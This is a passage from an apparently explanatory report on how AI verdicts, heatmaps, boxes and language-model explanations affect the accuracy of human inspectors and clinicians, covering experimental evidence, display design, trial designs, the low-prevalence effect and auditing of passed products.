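*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that 226 of them saw the models' predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each participant decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of acute respiratory failure in nine patients.

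Some of the biased models relied on features unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations showed that the model was using such features.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an unbiased model's predictions and explanations. This gain includes any effect of the predictions alone. Biased models lowered accuracy. Clinicians who saw the biased models' explanations as well as their predictions were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant and accuracy was still lower than without AI.

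This is almost the reverse of the chocolate result, where people rejected a correct verdict after seeing a box on an intact bar. The clinicians saw highlights on irrelevant parts of the body and mostly failed to reject wrong predictions. One possible reason is that anyone can recognise an intact chocolate bar, but a clinician cannot tell from a highlight on bone in a chest X-ray that the model has learned to associate age with disease. An engineer looking at many such images might notice the pattern, but each clinician saw only nine patients.

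Highlighting the relevant area can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Six of the eight suggestions were correct. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the suggestion, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. With correct advice, the physicians who saw boxes made the right diagnosis 93% of the time, and the others 85%. With wrong advice, the figures were 24% and 26%. This difference was not significant, but the evidence is limited because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions.

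The physicians who saw boxes also accepted advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Everyone in this experiment received some explanation, so it does not show whether boxes are better or worse than advice alone. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the physicians who saw boxes accepted the wrong diagnosis or made another mistake, so a clear location gave them little protection.

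Two further experiments kept the AI's prediction the same and added a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but adding the heatmap did not significantly improve it further. In the other, Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps but overruled a slightly smaller share of the model's wrong verdicts.

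The neurosurgeons' totals combine correct and wrong predictions, so a benefit with one kind could have cancelled out harm with the other. This seems to have happened in a 2019 medical study included in Müller's review of attribution maps. The maps made physicians more accurate when a disease was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. A heatmap always marks something, and a physician who sees a coloured area may look for a reason for it.

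*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which radiologists received suggestions with written explanations from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is another case in which a familiar and convincing format failed to help people notice errors, but it provides little evidence about highlights because the explanations marked no location.

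### Photographs of animals and everyday objects

Most experiments on attribution maps use ordinary photographs. HIVE, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022 for evaluating explanations with people, includes two tasks that test whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In one, people see a photograph and four possible classes, each with its own heatmap. The classes have neutral names such as "class 1", so people can use only the heatmaps to choose among them. In the other, people see the model's prediction with an explanation and judge whether the prediction is right.

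Müller reports that the heatmaps in the first task helped people do better than random guessing, which is a low standard, and only when the model was correct. In the second task, people often accepted wrong predictions. Müller suggests that the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong. If a model mistakes one species of bird for another, the heatmaps for the wrong species and the right one will probably both cover the bird.

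The same thing can happen in a factory if a model mistakes a pencil mark for a crack and highlights it accurately. To catch the error, the operator has to know what a crack looks like, because the highlight would be in the same place if the mark were a crack. A highlight therefore makes it easier to check whether the model has located the defect correctly than whether it has identified it correctly.

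Other studies in Müller's review show that the effect of heatmaps depends on the task. In a 2021 experiment, heatmaps made no difference when people checked the labels of everyday objects. They made people less accurate when the images showed dog breeds that are hard to tell apart and the photographs had been altered to mislead the model. In another study, heatmaps did not help people estimate age from faces. Most people already know to look at wrinkles, but they cannot easily work out an age from them.

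Better heatmaps did not always prevent this. In one experiment, maps that marked sensible areas made people agree with the model whether it was right or not. In another, people with heatmaps agreed more often with the model's uncertain predictions and less often with its confident ones. An operator who saw only a convincing highlight might similarly overlook a score close to the threshold.

Showing what the model has found as well as where seems to work better than showing only where. Müller found six studies that combined a heatmap with information about the content of the marked area, such as similar images from the training data. In all six, the combination was more helpful than the heatmap alone. For a suspected crack, software could show photographs of confirmed cracks and of harmless lines beside the highlighted spot. None of these studies tested this on an inspection line, but it would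 directly address the problem of the pencil mark.

### What the reviews combine

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared attribution maps with no maps. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects under different conditions. Each percentage is the share of studies that found a result at least once, regardless of the size of the effect, so a factory cannot use them to estimate how much a highlight will help or harm its operators.

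The studies also differ from factory inspection in their participants and tasks. At least 62% recruited laypeople, and only 9% recruited experts in the subject of the images. Many asked participants to predict what the model would do rather than judge the image themselves. About half reported a statistical analysis.

Müller's review excluded the available studies of target detection because they compared AI with maps against no AI at all, so it could not assess whether maps help people find targets. Operators have to find small targets, and Müller expects attribution maps to be useful in such tasks because the main difficulty is knowing where to look, and decades of research on cues show that a correct location helps. Highlighting a scratch may therefore help operators even though the results for bird species and dog breeds were disappointing.

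A broader review by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which Müller summarises, pools studies of images, text and other data. People who had an AI and its explanations did better than people alone, but no better than people who had the AI without explanations. The experiment with neurosurgeons fits this pattern. The review included at most three studies of image classification, so its average mainly reflects other tasks, such as reading tables and text, where an explanation cannot simply mark a defect.

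Müller also found that people using maps usually did no better than the model alone. In a few studies they did better, but in some of those, people improved just as much with meaningless maps or no maps. An improvement over the model therefore does not by itself show that people used the maps to find its errors.

### Where factories differ

In studies of mammography, baggage screening, surgery, military targets and chocolate moulds, people miss more targets when a mark is somewhere else in the image. The size of the effect varies and some of the studies are weak, but the tasks are so different that a factory should expect the same from its own operators. In all of these fields, highlights also help people accept correct verdicts more than they help them reject wrong ones.

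The Siemens workers are the main exception, since those with heatmaps overruled more of the model's wrong verdicts. They could compare each board with a picture of a good one, which radiologists and baggage screeners cannot do. The benefit of heatmaps at Siemens may therefore depend on identical products and a reliable reference image.

False alarms also did less harm in chocolate inspection than in medicine, probably because an intact bar is easy to recognise. Mammogram readers must distinguish cancers from harmless lumps, and baggage screeners may confuse explosives with ordinary organic material. Parts of an X-ray image can overlap, and objects in a suitcase can lie at unusual angles. Where harmless marks look much like defects, as on natural leather, medical results may be a better guide than results from chocolate or circuit boards.

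This ambiguity could also explain why leaving a target without a box caused no significant harm in the chocolate experiments, while leaving one without a prompt was associated with the largest drop in the mammography study. A person who notices a fractured chocolate bar will reject it with or without a box, but a mammogram reader who notices a doubtful shadow may decide that it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Plants with borderline defects should therefore be wary of displays that make an unmarked product look as if the model has cleared every part of it.

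The evidence on professional experience is mixed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students under every condition, but the difference was not significant. The mammography results suggest that poor cues harm the most skilled readers more than others. If this is also true of inspectors, a trial limited to new employees could make highlights look more beneficial than they would be for the whole workforce.

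Misplaced highlights may do more harm in factories because workers spend less time on each image. The radiologists in the study by Senoner and colleagues took about 11 seconds per image, roughly twice as long as the factory workers. Medical studies in which people can examine each image at length may therefore underestimate the harm on a fast production line.

The consequences of an error can also change which mistakes people make. A missed cancer can be fatal, so doctors have reason to investigate a doubtful highlight even if it is probably a false alarm. In a factory, people often notice the cost of rejecting good products first, so an operator has more reason than a doctor to approve a product after finding the highlighted area intact.

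## Showing the highlight to the operator

A misplaced mark makes people miss more targets, but the harm may depend on how the software draws the mark and when it appears. A factory can change both without retraining the model. Operators' preferences alone are not enough to choose a display. In Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, ten radiologists looked for lung nodules using three displays of AI results. The display affected the radiologists' performance, but their preferences did not match their performance.

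### Heatmap, outline or box

A heatmap shows how suspicious each area is, while a box or outline marks only the areas above a threshold, so the operator can't see how close other areas came to it. The Siemens workers saw heatmaps, and the volunteers in the chocolate study saw boxes. Both displays helped when the marks were right, but the tasks differed too much to compare the displays.

A closed line does more than show where to look. In *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993) asked radiology residents to find faint simulated tumours. Two short lines on a blank screen first showed the residents where to look. The X-ray then appeared for a fifth of a second, either plain or with a black circle around the same area. Tumour-free images had circles too, so a circle did not indicate whether a tumour was present. Since the residents already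 knew where to look, any benefit came from having the circle on the image.

The team measured accuracy as AUROC, here the chance that a resident rates an image with a tumour as more suspicious than one without. Five residents who searched whole X-rays for 15 seconds without help scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The lines raised the score to 0.61, and the circle raised it to 0.77. In a separate eye-tracking test, 15% of the points where residents rested their gaze were on the tumour when there was a circle, compared with 8% without one.

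In the last experiment, some images also had a tumour just outside the marked area. Four residents had to judge the inside and the outside separately.

| | Lines only | Lines and circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found inside the area | 59% | 81% |
| False reports inside | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours found outside the area | 35% | 18% |
| False reports outside | 16% | 15% |

The circle helped residents find tumours inside it and halved the share they found outside. The loss outside is less certain than the gain inside, because the fall in AUROC outside the circle was not statistically significant. Residents also had no time to move their eyes, whereas an operator would. But the volunteers who inspected chocolate moulds had five seconds for each one, and they too missed more defects outside a misplaced box.

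In earlier work, Krupinski and colleagues found that only a complete circle greatly improved performance. Less complete shapes, such as a dashed circle, led to more false reports. A closed outline therefore suits a plant where highlights are usually accurate and defects are hard to tell from their surroundings. If highlights are often misplaced, an arrow might interfere less with the operator's search of the rest of the image, but these experiments did not test arrows.

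The outline doesn't have to fit the defect tightly. The circles were three to eight times as wide as the tumours, which were rarely at the centre. If the highlight on a 20-pixel defect is 15 pixels off, a 20-pixel box leaves out most of the defect, while a 60-pixel box contains all of it.

The size of a mark should have only one meaning. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system that drew larger marks where cancer was more likely. In the experiment with 220 physicians and simulated advice on chest X-rays, the boxes were less precise when the AI was less confident, according to RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*. An operator who sees a large box could take it to mean a large defect, a likely one or an uncertain location.

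Boxes on some images may also affect how people judge images without them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. In three of the sessions, a simulated AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal", and it wrongly labelled four images with cancer as normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% with the labels alone, and 20.7% when the images labelled abnormal also had boxes.

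Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on abnormal images and left more attention for the others. But the improvement amounts to two or three decisions out of only 20, since five people each judged four images. The session with boxes also always came last, after everyone had seen the X-rays three times. Boxes gave no clear protection against false alarms, which radiologists accepted 80.5% of the time with boxes and 86.0% without.

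### Overlay or side-by-side view

An overlay puts the highlight where the operator needs to look, but it can hide the evidence. Blending a colour into the image at 60% opacity leaves 40% of the original contrast, so a scratch that is 0.10 brighter than the surrounding metal, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be only 0.04 brighter. An outline drawn just outside the defect avoids this loss of contrast.

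A side-by-side view, like Sandia's, leaves one image unmarked. The operator must then find the marked position in the other image, which is easy on a circuit board with distinctive components but hard on a mould with 81 similar chocolate bars. Linked cursors or a grid would help the operator match positions.

In a third arrangement, the mammography system with variable marks put the marks on a separate, reduced-resolution copy of the image and offered a high-resolution view of the marked regions. In a factory, this could make the marked areas much easier to inspect than the rest, so operators should be able to zoom in on any part of the image in the same way.

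Software can also let the operator switch the overlay on and off. It should probably show the original image first, because in Müller's later chocolate experiment, heatmaps changed people's decisions only when they did not look at the original.

### Colour scale and threshold

A heatmap needs a rule for turning values into colours. Suppose the software colours a patch blue if its value is below half the scale's maximum, yellow from half to three-quarters, and red above that. A fixed scale has the same maximum for every product. If the maximum is 6.0, patches turn yellow at 3.0, which is also the threshold for failing the metal plates in the earlier examples. A stretched scale uses the highest value in each image as its maximum.

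The table shows both scales on one good plate with nine patches. Its highest value is 1.2, so the model passes it easily.

| Row | Values | Fixed scale, maximum 6.0 | Stretched scale, maximum 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 | Blue, blue, blue | Blue, yellow, blue |
| Centre | 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 | Blue, blue, blue | Yellow, red, red |
| Bottom | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | Blue, blue, blue | Blue, blue, blue |

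The patch with the highest value is at 20% of the maximum on the fixed scale (1.2/6.0) and at 100% on the stretched scale. With stretching, the good plate has two red patches and two yellow ones. The damaged plate from the PatchCore example, with a peak of 5.0, would have only one of each on its own stretched scale, so the good plate looks worse.

Stretching can also hide a defect. If a harmless fibre has a value of 12.0 and a crack on the same plate has 3.4, the crack appears blue because it is at 28% of the maximum, even though it is above the threshold for failing the plate. On the fixed scale, the fibre would be red and the crack yellow.

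At Siemens, areas without warm colours probably helped workers approve good boards. A stretched scale would have put red somewhere on every board whose values were not all zero. But if the fixed scale's maximum is far too high, real defects appear blue. An engineer can set the maximum from the verdict threshold and should check it again after any change to the camera, lighting or model.

Attribution maps are harder to put on a fixed scale because their values often have no natural unit, and software usually stretches them to fill the colour range. It makes sense to show such a map only on failed products, or to reduce it to an outline. The colours in any heatmap should also differ in brightness, so that colour-blind operators can tell them apart, and should not match colours on the product.

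### A reference image of a good product

A reference image gives the operator something to compare with the marked area. Everyone in the circuit-board experiments had one, so the results do not show how much it contributed.

The software can show the whole reference product or enlarge the same area in both pictures. The enlarged pair is quicker to compare, but the whole picture helps more if the highlight is misplaced. Products with harmless variations need several references, because an operator who sees only one may reject a good product for differing from it.

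For parts with a fixed layout, the reference image shown to the operator should come from the same position on a good product. It must also show the current version of the product, or operators will reject boards for containing a new component. PatchCore's stored patch closest to the marked one can be displayed instead, but it shows what the model compared, not necessarily what belongs there. Where a capacitor is missing, the closest patch may be bare board from another position, which would make the gap look normal.

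### One highlight or several

A single mark is quick to check, but it may encourage the operator to look no further. Adding more marks increases the chance that one is on the defect, but it also gives the operator more harmless places to examine.

Suppose that the software draws one mark on each of the 65 failed products in the invented batch, and that each defective product has one defect. The mark is on the defect in 12 products. If the software draws a second mark, it is on the defect in two of the four defective products where the first mark missed.

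| Marks per failed product | Marks to check | Marks on a defect | Defective products with no mark on the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65 | 12 (18%) | 4 |
| Two | 130 | 14 (11%) | 2 |

Adding a second mark halves the number of defective products whose defect is unmarked, but 63 of the 65 additional marks are on intact areas. Operators who learn this may stop checking second marks.

In mammography, the system with variable marks produced about 2.5 false marks per case of four films. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the computer's marks. Those rejections may have been correct, but anyone who rejects marks all day could easily reject a correct mark.

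Operators still need to search the unmarked area when an image has several marks. In the experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, residents found tumours outside the circle equally often whether or not they had reported one inside it. The circle seems to have reduced detection outside it by drawing attention inwards, not because residents were satisfied with what they had already found. Additional circles could have the same effect.

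### Judging before seeing the highlight

The software can hide the verdict and highlight until the operator has answered. The operator can then make the first search without being interrupted by a misplaced mark or reassured by the absence of one. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the United States regulator similarly required radiologists to interpret mammograms before seeing the computer's marks, and forbade them from disregarding their own findings because the computer hadn't marked them.

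The best evidence for having operators search the image before they see the highlight is the laboratory experiment with mammograms described earlier. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall but more of the cancers that were correctly marked, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their answer.

Other experiments include unaided judgements but do not test this order. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes six breast radiologists who read 200 examinations without AI, then with it, then with Grad-CAM heatmaps as well. The sessions were at least a month apart, so the design compares readings with and without help but does not test the effect of answering first and seeing the highlight moments later.

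The added time depends on how many products the operator reviews. Siemens workers took about 5 seconds per board. If checking a highlight after an independent judgement takes another 2 seconds, reviewing the 65 failed products in the invented batch takes about 2 more minutes, and reviewing all 1,000 products takes about 33 more minutes. The plant also loses any time that highlights would have saved during the search. In the second chocolate experiment, boxes saved one second on each false alarm.

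If this isn't practical, a plant could show the highlight immediately but ask the operator to search again with the mark hidden before overruling a fail. Searching the 53 products with an intact marked area for 5 seconds each would take about 4.4 minutes. The operator would get another chance to find the four defects with misplaced highlights, but the extra search wouldn't help with the defects on products that passed. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

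Keeping a record of the AI's verdicts may also affect how operators check them. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. The radiologists accepted 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they expected a record and 80.5% when they did not. Operators may likewise hesitate to overrule a model if they think managers count every disagreement against them.

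Another way to save time is to show more detail only when the model is uncertain. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes this for two food-production systems, one that inspects trays of frozen seafood and one that inspects oxygen indicators on a conveyor. When confidence is above 0.90, the operator sees only the verdict and minimal statistics. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the software shows subtle overlays, and below 0.60 it automatically displays the location, measurements and notes on uncertainty. High-risk products get the full display at any confidence up to 0.90.

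These thresholds are starting points, and Aharari has proposed a trial with operators but has not yet reported one. The policy reduces clutter but fails when the model is wrong with high confidence. If the model passes a cracked part with a confidence of 0.95, the operator sees the least evidence, even if the crack is serious. Showing full evidence for a random sample of high-confidence verdicts would reveal some of these errors.

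### Explanations written by a language model

Some systems add text to the highlight. Nguyen and colleagues' inspection system combines visual explanations with text from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. They designed it to run on mobile devices and to make sense to people without AI training.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to such text. They recruited 128 people online and showed them seven explanation images, each with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol, a multimodal language model. One image was a circuit-board heatmap from the Siemens research, and the others explained predictions such as credit risk and demand for rental bikes. Some people saw all the images without text first and others saw them with text first, to limit the effect of order on the comparison.

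After each image, participants rated their understanding of how the model works and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5. With text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The circuit-board heatmap had the largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar, as were those of an earlier test with 63 people and text from GPT-4o.

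The gain in trust is hard to interpret because the prompt asked the language model to include relevant accuracy improvements from the original research. The text for the circuit board therefore reported the gains in balanced accuracy and defect detection at Siemens. Participants may have trusted the prediction more because they had just read about those gains, whether or not they understood the heatmap better.

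Truss and colleagues found that people whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding explanation can create an illusion of understanding, and the ratings cannot distinguish this from real understanding. Participants did not inspect the boards for defects, so it is unknown whether the text would help them notice a false alarm, a miss or a misplaced highlight, or would make them accept more errors. At Siemens, workers with and without heatmaps reported almost the same trust, yet those with heatmaps made far fewer errors. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for counting errors, and Truss and colleagues recommend error-detection tasks for future work.

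The text is also too long for a production line. The circuit-board explanation has about 200 words, which would take most of a minute to read, while Siemens workers spent 5 seconds on each board. Most of it describes the system and the colours, and would be the same for every board. A factory could cover that part once in training and display only the text about the product being inspected.

### How accurate the text is

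Truss and colleagues note that generated text can be wrong because the heatmap may not reflect what the inspection model used, or because the language model may misread the heatmap. Even an accurate description of a misplaced highlight can send the operator to the wrong part of the board.

A careful description may add little. The circuit-board text placed the suspected anomaly on the left side, near a connector or component, and included an instruction to look for a "missing, incorrect, misaligned, or faulty component", which covers nearly everything that can be wrong with a component. A more specific description would be more useful but also easier to get wrong.

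While developing the prompt, Truss and colleagues compared trial outputs with explanations written by experts and chose the version that came closest. This comparison and the participants' ratings do not measure how often language models correctly describe or locate industrial defects. A factory would have to measure that on its own products, scoring defect location and type separately.

The test should include false alarms, because they can outnumber real defects. In the invented batch, 12 failed products have a highlight on the defect and 53 have one on an intact area. Suppose a language model describes all 12 defects correctly but also describes a defect on only 20% of the intact areas, or about 11 products. Almost half of its 23 defect descriptions would then be false.

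Medical readers sometimes accept such errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a case in which four of five readers accepted a language model's wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five chose the right diagnosis after reading the model's correct, well-argued suggestion. These selected examples give no overall rate, but they show that text can correct or mislead a reader.

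To find out which happens more often, researchers have to separate the effect of the text from that of the verdict. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues did this in a radiology experiment with 2,020 assessments. Some radiologists worked without a language model, some saw only the model's diagnosis, and others saw the diagnosis with one of two kinds of explanation. A factory could use the same design by showing one group of operators the highlight alone and another the highlight with text, and by including products for which the text is wrong.

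## Measuring whether operators catch the model's errors

A plant has to measure whether highlights help its own operators, because it can't predict this from published experiments. The effect depends on how often the model errs, how often its highlights are in the wrong place, and how easily people recognise an intact area.

### A trial in two stages

In the first stage, operators work away from the line and judge products whose true condition the plant has established independently, for instance with an electrical test, with a microscope, or by cutting the product open. Another inspector's opinion is not enough, since inspectors in See's experiment rejected 35% of the good parts.

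The trial compares three displays: the image alone, the image with a verdict, and the image with a verdict and a highlight. Operators may remember a product they have already judged, so the plant divides the products into three equal sets and rotates the displays.

| Operators | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | Verdict | Verdict and highlight |
| Group 2 | Verdict | Verdict and highlight | No AI |
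| Group 3 | Verdict and highlight | No AI | Verdict |

If everyone inspects the sets in the order A, B, C, each display appears once with each set and once in each position, so neither an easy set nor practice gained along the way can favour one display. Every operator uses all three displays, so even a plant with a dozen inspectors can include the display without AI, which the Siemens factory had too few people to do.

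Each set should contain every combination of verdict and highlight. A set of 100 might include 20 defective products with a correct highlight, 15 defective products with a misplaced one, 15 defective products that the model passed, 20 false alarms and 30 good products that the model passed. Twelve operators would then make 180 decisions per display about products with misplaced highlights. Those decisions would cover 45 different products, whereas the Siemens results on wrong verdicts are based on five boards. The errors should come from the plant's own model, because errors that engineers invent may be easier to spot.

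The plant should report the error rate for each of the five cases under each display, because an overall average depends on the mix of cases, as it did with the chocolate moulds.

The second stage takes place on the line, where defects are rare and shifts are long. For several weeks, software randomly assigns a display to each shift, and supervisors slip in products whose condition is already known. Without these products, the plant could count how often operators overruled the model but not how often they were right.

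### Where defects escape on a line of 100,000 products

Suppose 500 of 100,000 products are defective. The model fails 450 of them and passes 50. It also fails 2% of the good products, which adds 1,990 false alarms. The highlight is misplaced on 20% of the 450 defective products that the model fails. Operators review only the 2,440 failed products.

Suppose also that operators err about as often as the volunteers who looked for fractures in chocolate. Operators who see only the verdict then overlook 30% of the defects. Those who also see a highlight overlook 2% when it is correct and 54% when it is misplaced.

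| Defective products | Number | Escapes, verdict alone | Escapes, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the model, no review | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Failed, highlight on the defect | 360 | 108 | 7 |
| Failed, highlight misplaced | 90 | 27 | 49 |
| Total | 500 | 185 | 106 |

Highlights prevent 79 defective products from escaping. Nearly all the remaining escapes come from the model's misses and from misplaced highlights, in almost equal numbers. Halving the misses would prevent about 22 more escapes, and halving the share of misplaced highlights would prevent about 23.

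The 50 misses escape under both displays, however accurate the anomaly map is, because no operator opens those images.

Operators who review only failed products can increase the number of escapes but cannot reduce it. If the plant discarded everything the model failed, only 50 defective products would escape, but it would lose all 1,990 good products that the model failed. With highlights, operators who wrongly reject 7% of these good products save about 1,850 of them, and 56 defective products escape. Whether this is better for the plant depends on what each kind of error costs.

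At 5 seconds each, operators need 3.4 hours to review the failed products and would need another 135 to review the other 97,560. If they found half of the 50 missed defects, each defect found would take more than five hours of work. Without AI, operators would need 139 hours to inspect everything and, at the industry's average detection rate of 80%, would miss 100 defective products.

### Agreement, trust and speed

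Agreement with the model is easy to record but would be misleading here. If operators who see only the verdict wrongly reject 10% of the false alarms, they agree with 21% of the model's fails. With highlights, they agree with 22%. A manager tracking agreement would see almost no change, even though operators let through 56 defects instead of 135. An operator who rejected every product the model failed would have perfect agreement and correct none of the false alarms.

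Trust ratings are no better, since they can stay the same while errors fall sharply, as they did at Siemens.

People can inspect faster because they search less. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies in which working speed strongly affected accuracy, with similar results for different products. It also gives a method for finding the most economical speed. To use it, a plant needs its error rates as well as its inspection times.

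### Why people miss rare defects

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) compared searches for common and rare targets. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

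People could miss more because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these as sensitivity and criterion:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the defect detection rate, and the false alarm rate here is the share of good products that the person rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose an inspector's results change like this when defects become rare:

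| | Defects found | Good products rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects common | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Defects rare | 70% | 2.1% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The inspector tells good products from defective ones as well as before, but is now more reluctant to reject products. Misses have tripled, yet anyone tracking only the plant's scrap rate would think inspection had improved.

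Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The change in sensitivity was small and not significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Feedback after every image also enlarged the shift, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Factory inspectors rarely get such feedback. On the other hand, most of the experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of images, and very few went below 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches and found that people were highly prone to error when items were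 extremely rare.

The model changes how rare defects are among the products that operators see. On the line of 100,000 products, 18% of those the model fails are defective, so the effect of rarity should be fairly weak there. Only about one in 1,950 of the products it passes is defective, and operators who reviewed them all might find far fewer than half of the defects the model missed. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a similar decline, the "fault rate effect", in which detection worsens with each reinspection.

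The low-prevalence effect has been hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. This neither made their searches more thorough nor reduced the effect. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when people only had to choose the item that looked most like a target, but it came back when they also had to decide whether that item was a target. Highlighting the most suspicious spot on every passed product might have the same weakness, since the operator would still have to decide whether a spot that is almost always harmless is a defect.

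### Planted test products

Airports measure screeners' vigilance with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. When a screener detects one, the software immediately identifies it as a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard get more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve detection. In their last experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary images raised detection in the ordinary images from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. Detection rose by 8.4 points for the letter used in 80% of the planted images and by 3.0 points for the other letter, which was not a significant increase. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the planted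 images.

A plant that tests its operators only with scratches may therefore make them better at finding scratches without learning whether they catch cracks. The tests should cover the defects and model errors that matter most. They should include some failed products with a misplaced highlight and, if passed products are sampled, some of those with an unmarked defect. The letters were also much simpler than factory products, and a quarter of all images were planted, a larger share than any production line could use.

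Planted targets helped even without feedback, but people who received feedback on them did better overall. This is consistent with the finding of Caruso and colleagues, because feedback after every image mostly confirms that there was no target, whereas feedback on planted targets reminds people that targets exist.

If operators find 80 of 100 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 71% to 87%. If they find 16 of 20, it is about 58% to 92%, so a factory shouldn't judge one person on a few tests. The measured rate may also overstate how many defects operators catch on a line without tests, because the tests keep people alert.

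Operators should be tested throughout the shift. Rožanec and colleagues found that people labelled defects less accurately as time went on, which they attribute to fatigue. They suggest using synthetic images to check attention. If a plant uses real defective products instead, the line must be able to remove any that an operator approves.

### Auditing products that the model passed

Planted tests measure the operators. To estimate how many defects the model misses, the plant has to examine a random sample of passed products. If a share p of them is defective, the chance of finding no defects in n products is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

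(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

A clean sample of 300 sounds reassuring but shows very little on this line.

| Random passes with no defects | 95% upper bound | Defects possible among 97,560 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 970 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 97 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 49 |

The bound for 300 products allows for more missed defects than the whole batch contains. With the 50 misses assumed here, a sample of 300 would include none of them 86% of the time. Audits of this size can reveal a serious failure, such as a model that stopped detecting cracks after the lighting changed, but they can't confirm a low miss rate. A plant can combine random samples from several months, as long as the model and the product stay the same.

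The formula also assumes that the auditor finds every defect. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* points out that human inspectors also make errors in acceptance sampling. If the auditor finds only 80% of defects, the bound for 300 clean products rises to 1.2%. For audits, using measuring instruments is better than looking at the same photograph again.

An additional sample of products that scored just below the threshold will probably turn up more defects per hour. The plant should keep this sample's results separate, because they don't represent passed products in general.

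### What to log

For each product, the log should record the model's verdict, score, threshold and version, the highlight exactly as the operator saw it, and the operator's decision and when it was made. Operators who reject a product should also mark the defect, which shows whether they found it at the highlight or elsewhere. A serial number links the record to later findings from tests, repairs and customer returns.

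| Verdict and highlight | Operator | Later finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, intact area marked | Approves | Good | The operator corrected a false alarm |
| Fail, intact area marked | Approves | Crack elsewhere | A misplaced highlight led to an escape |
| Fail, crack marked | Approves | Crack | The operator misjudged the crack |
| Pass, no mark | No review | Crack | The model missed the defect |

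The first two records are identical until the later finding arrives. A plant without later findings would count both as successful corrections.

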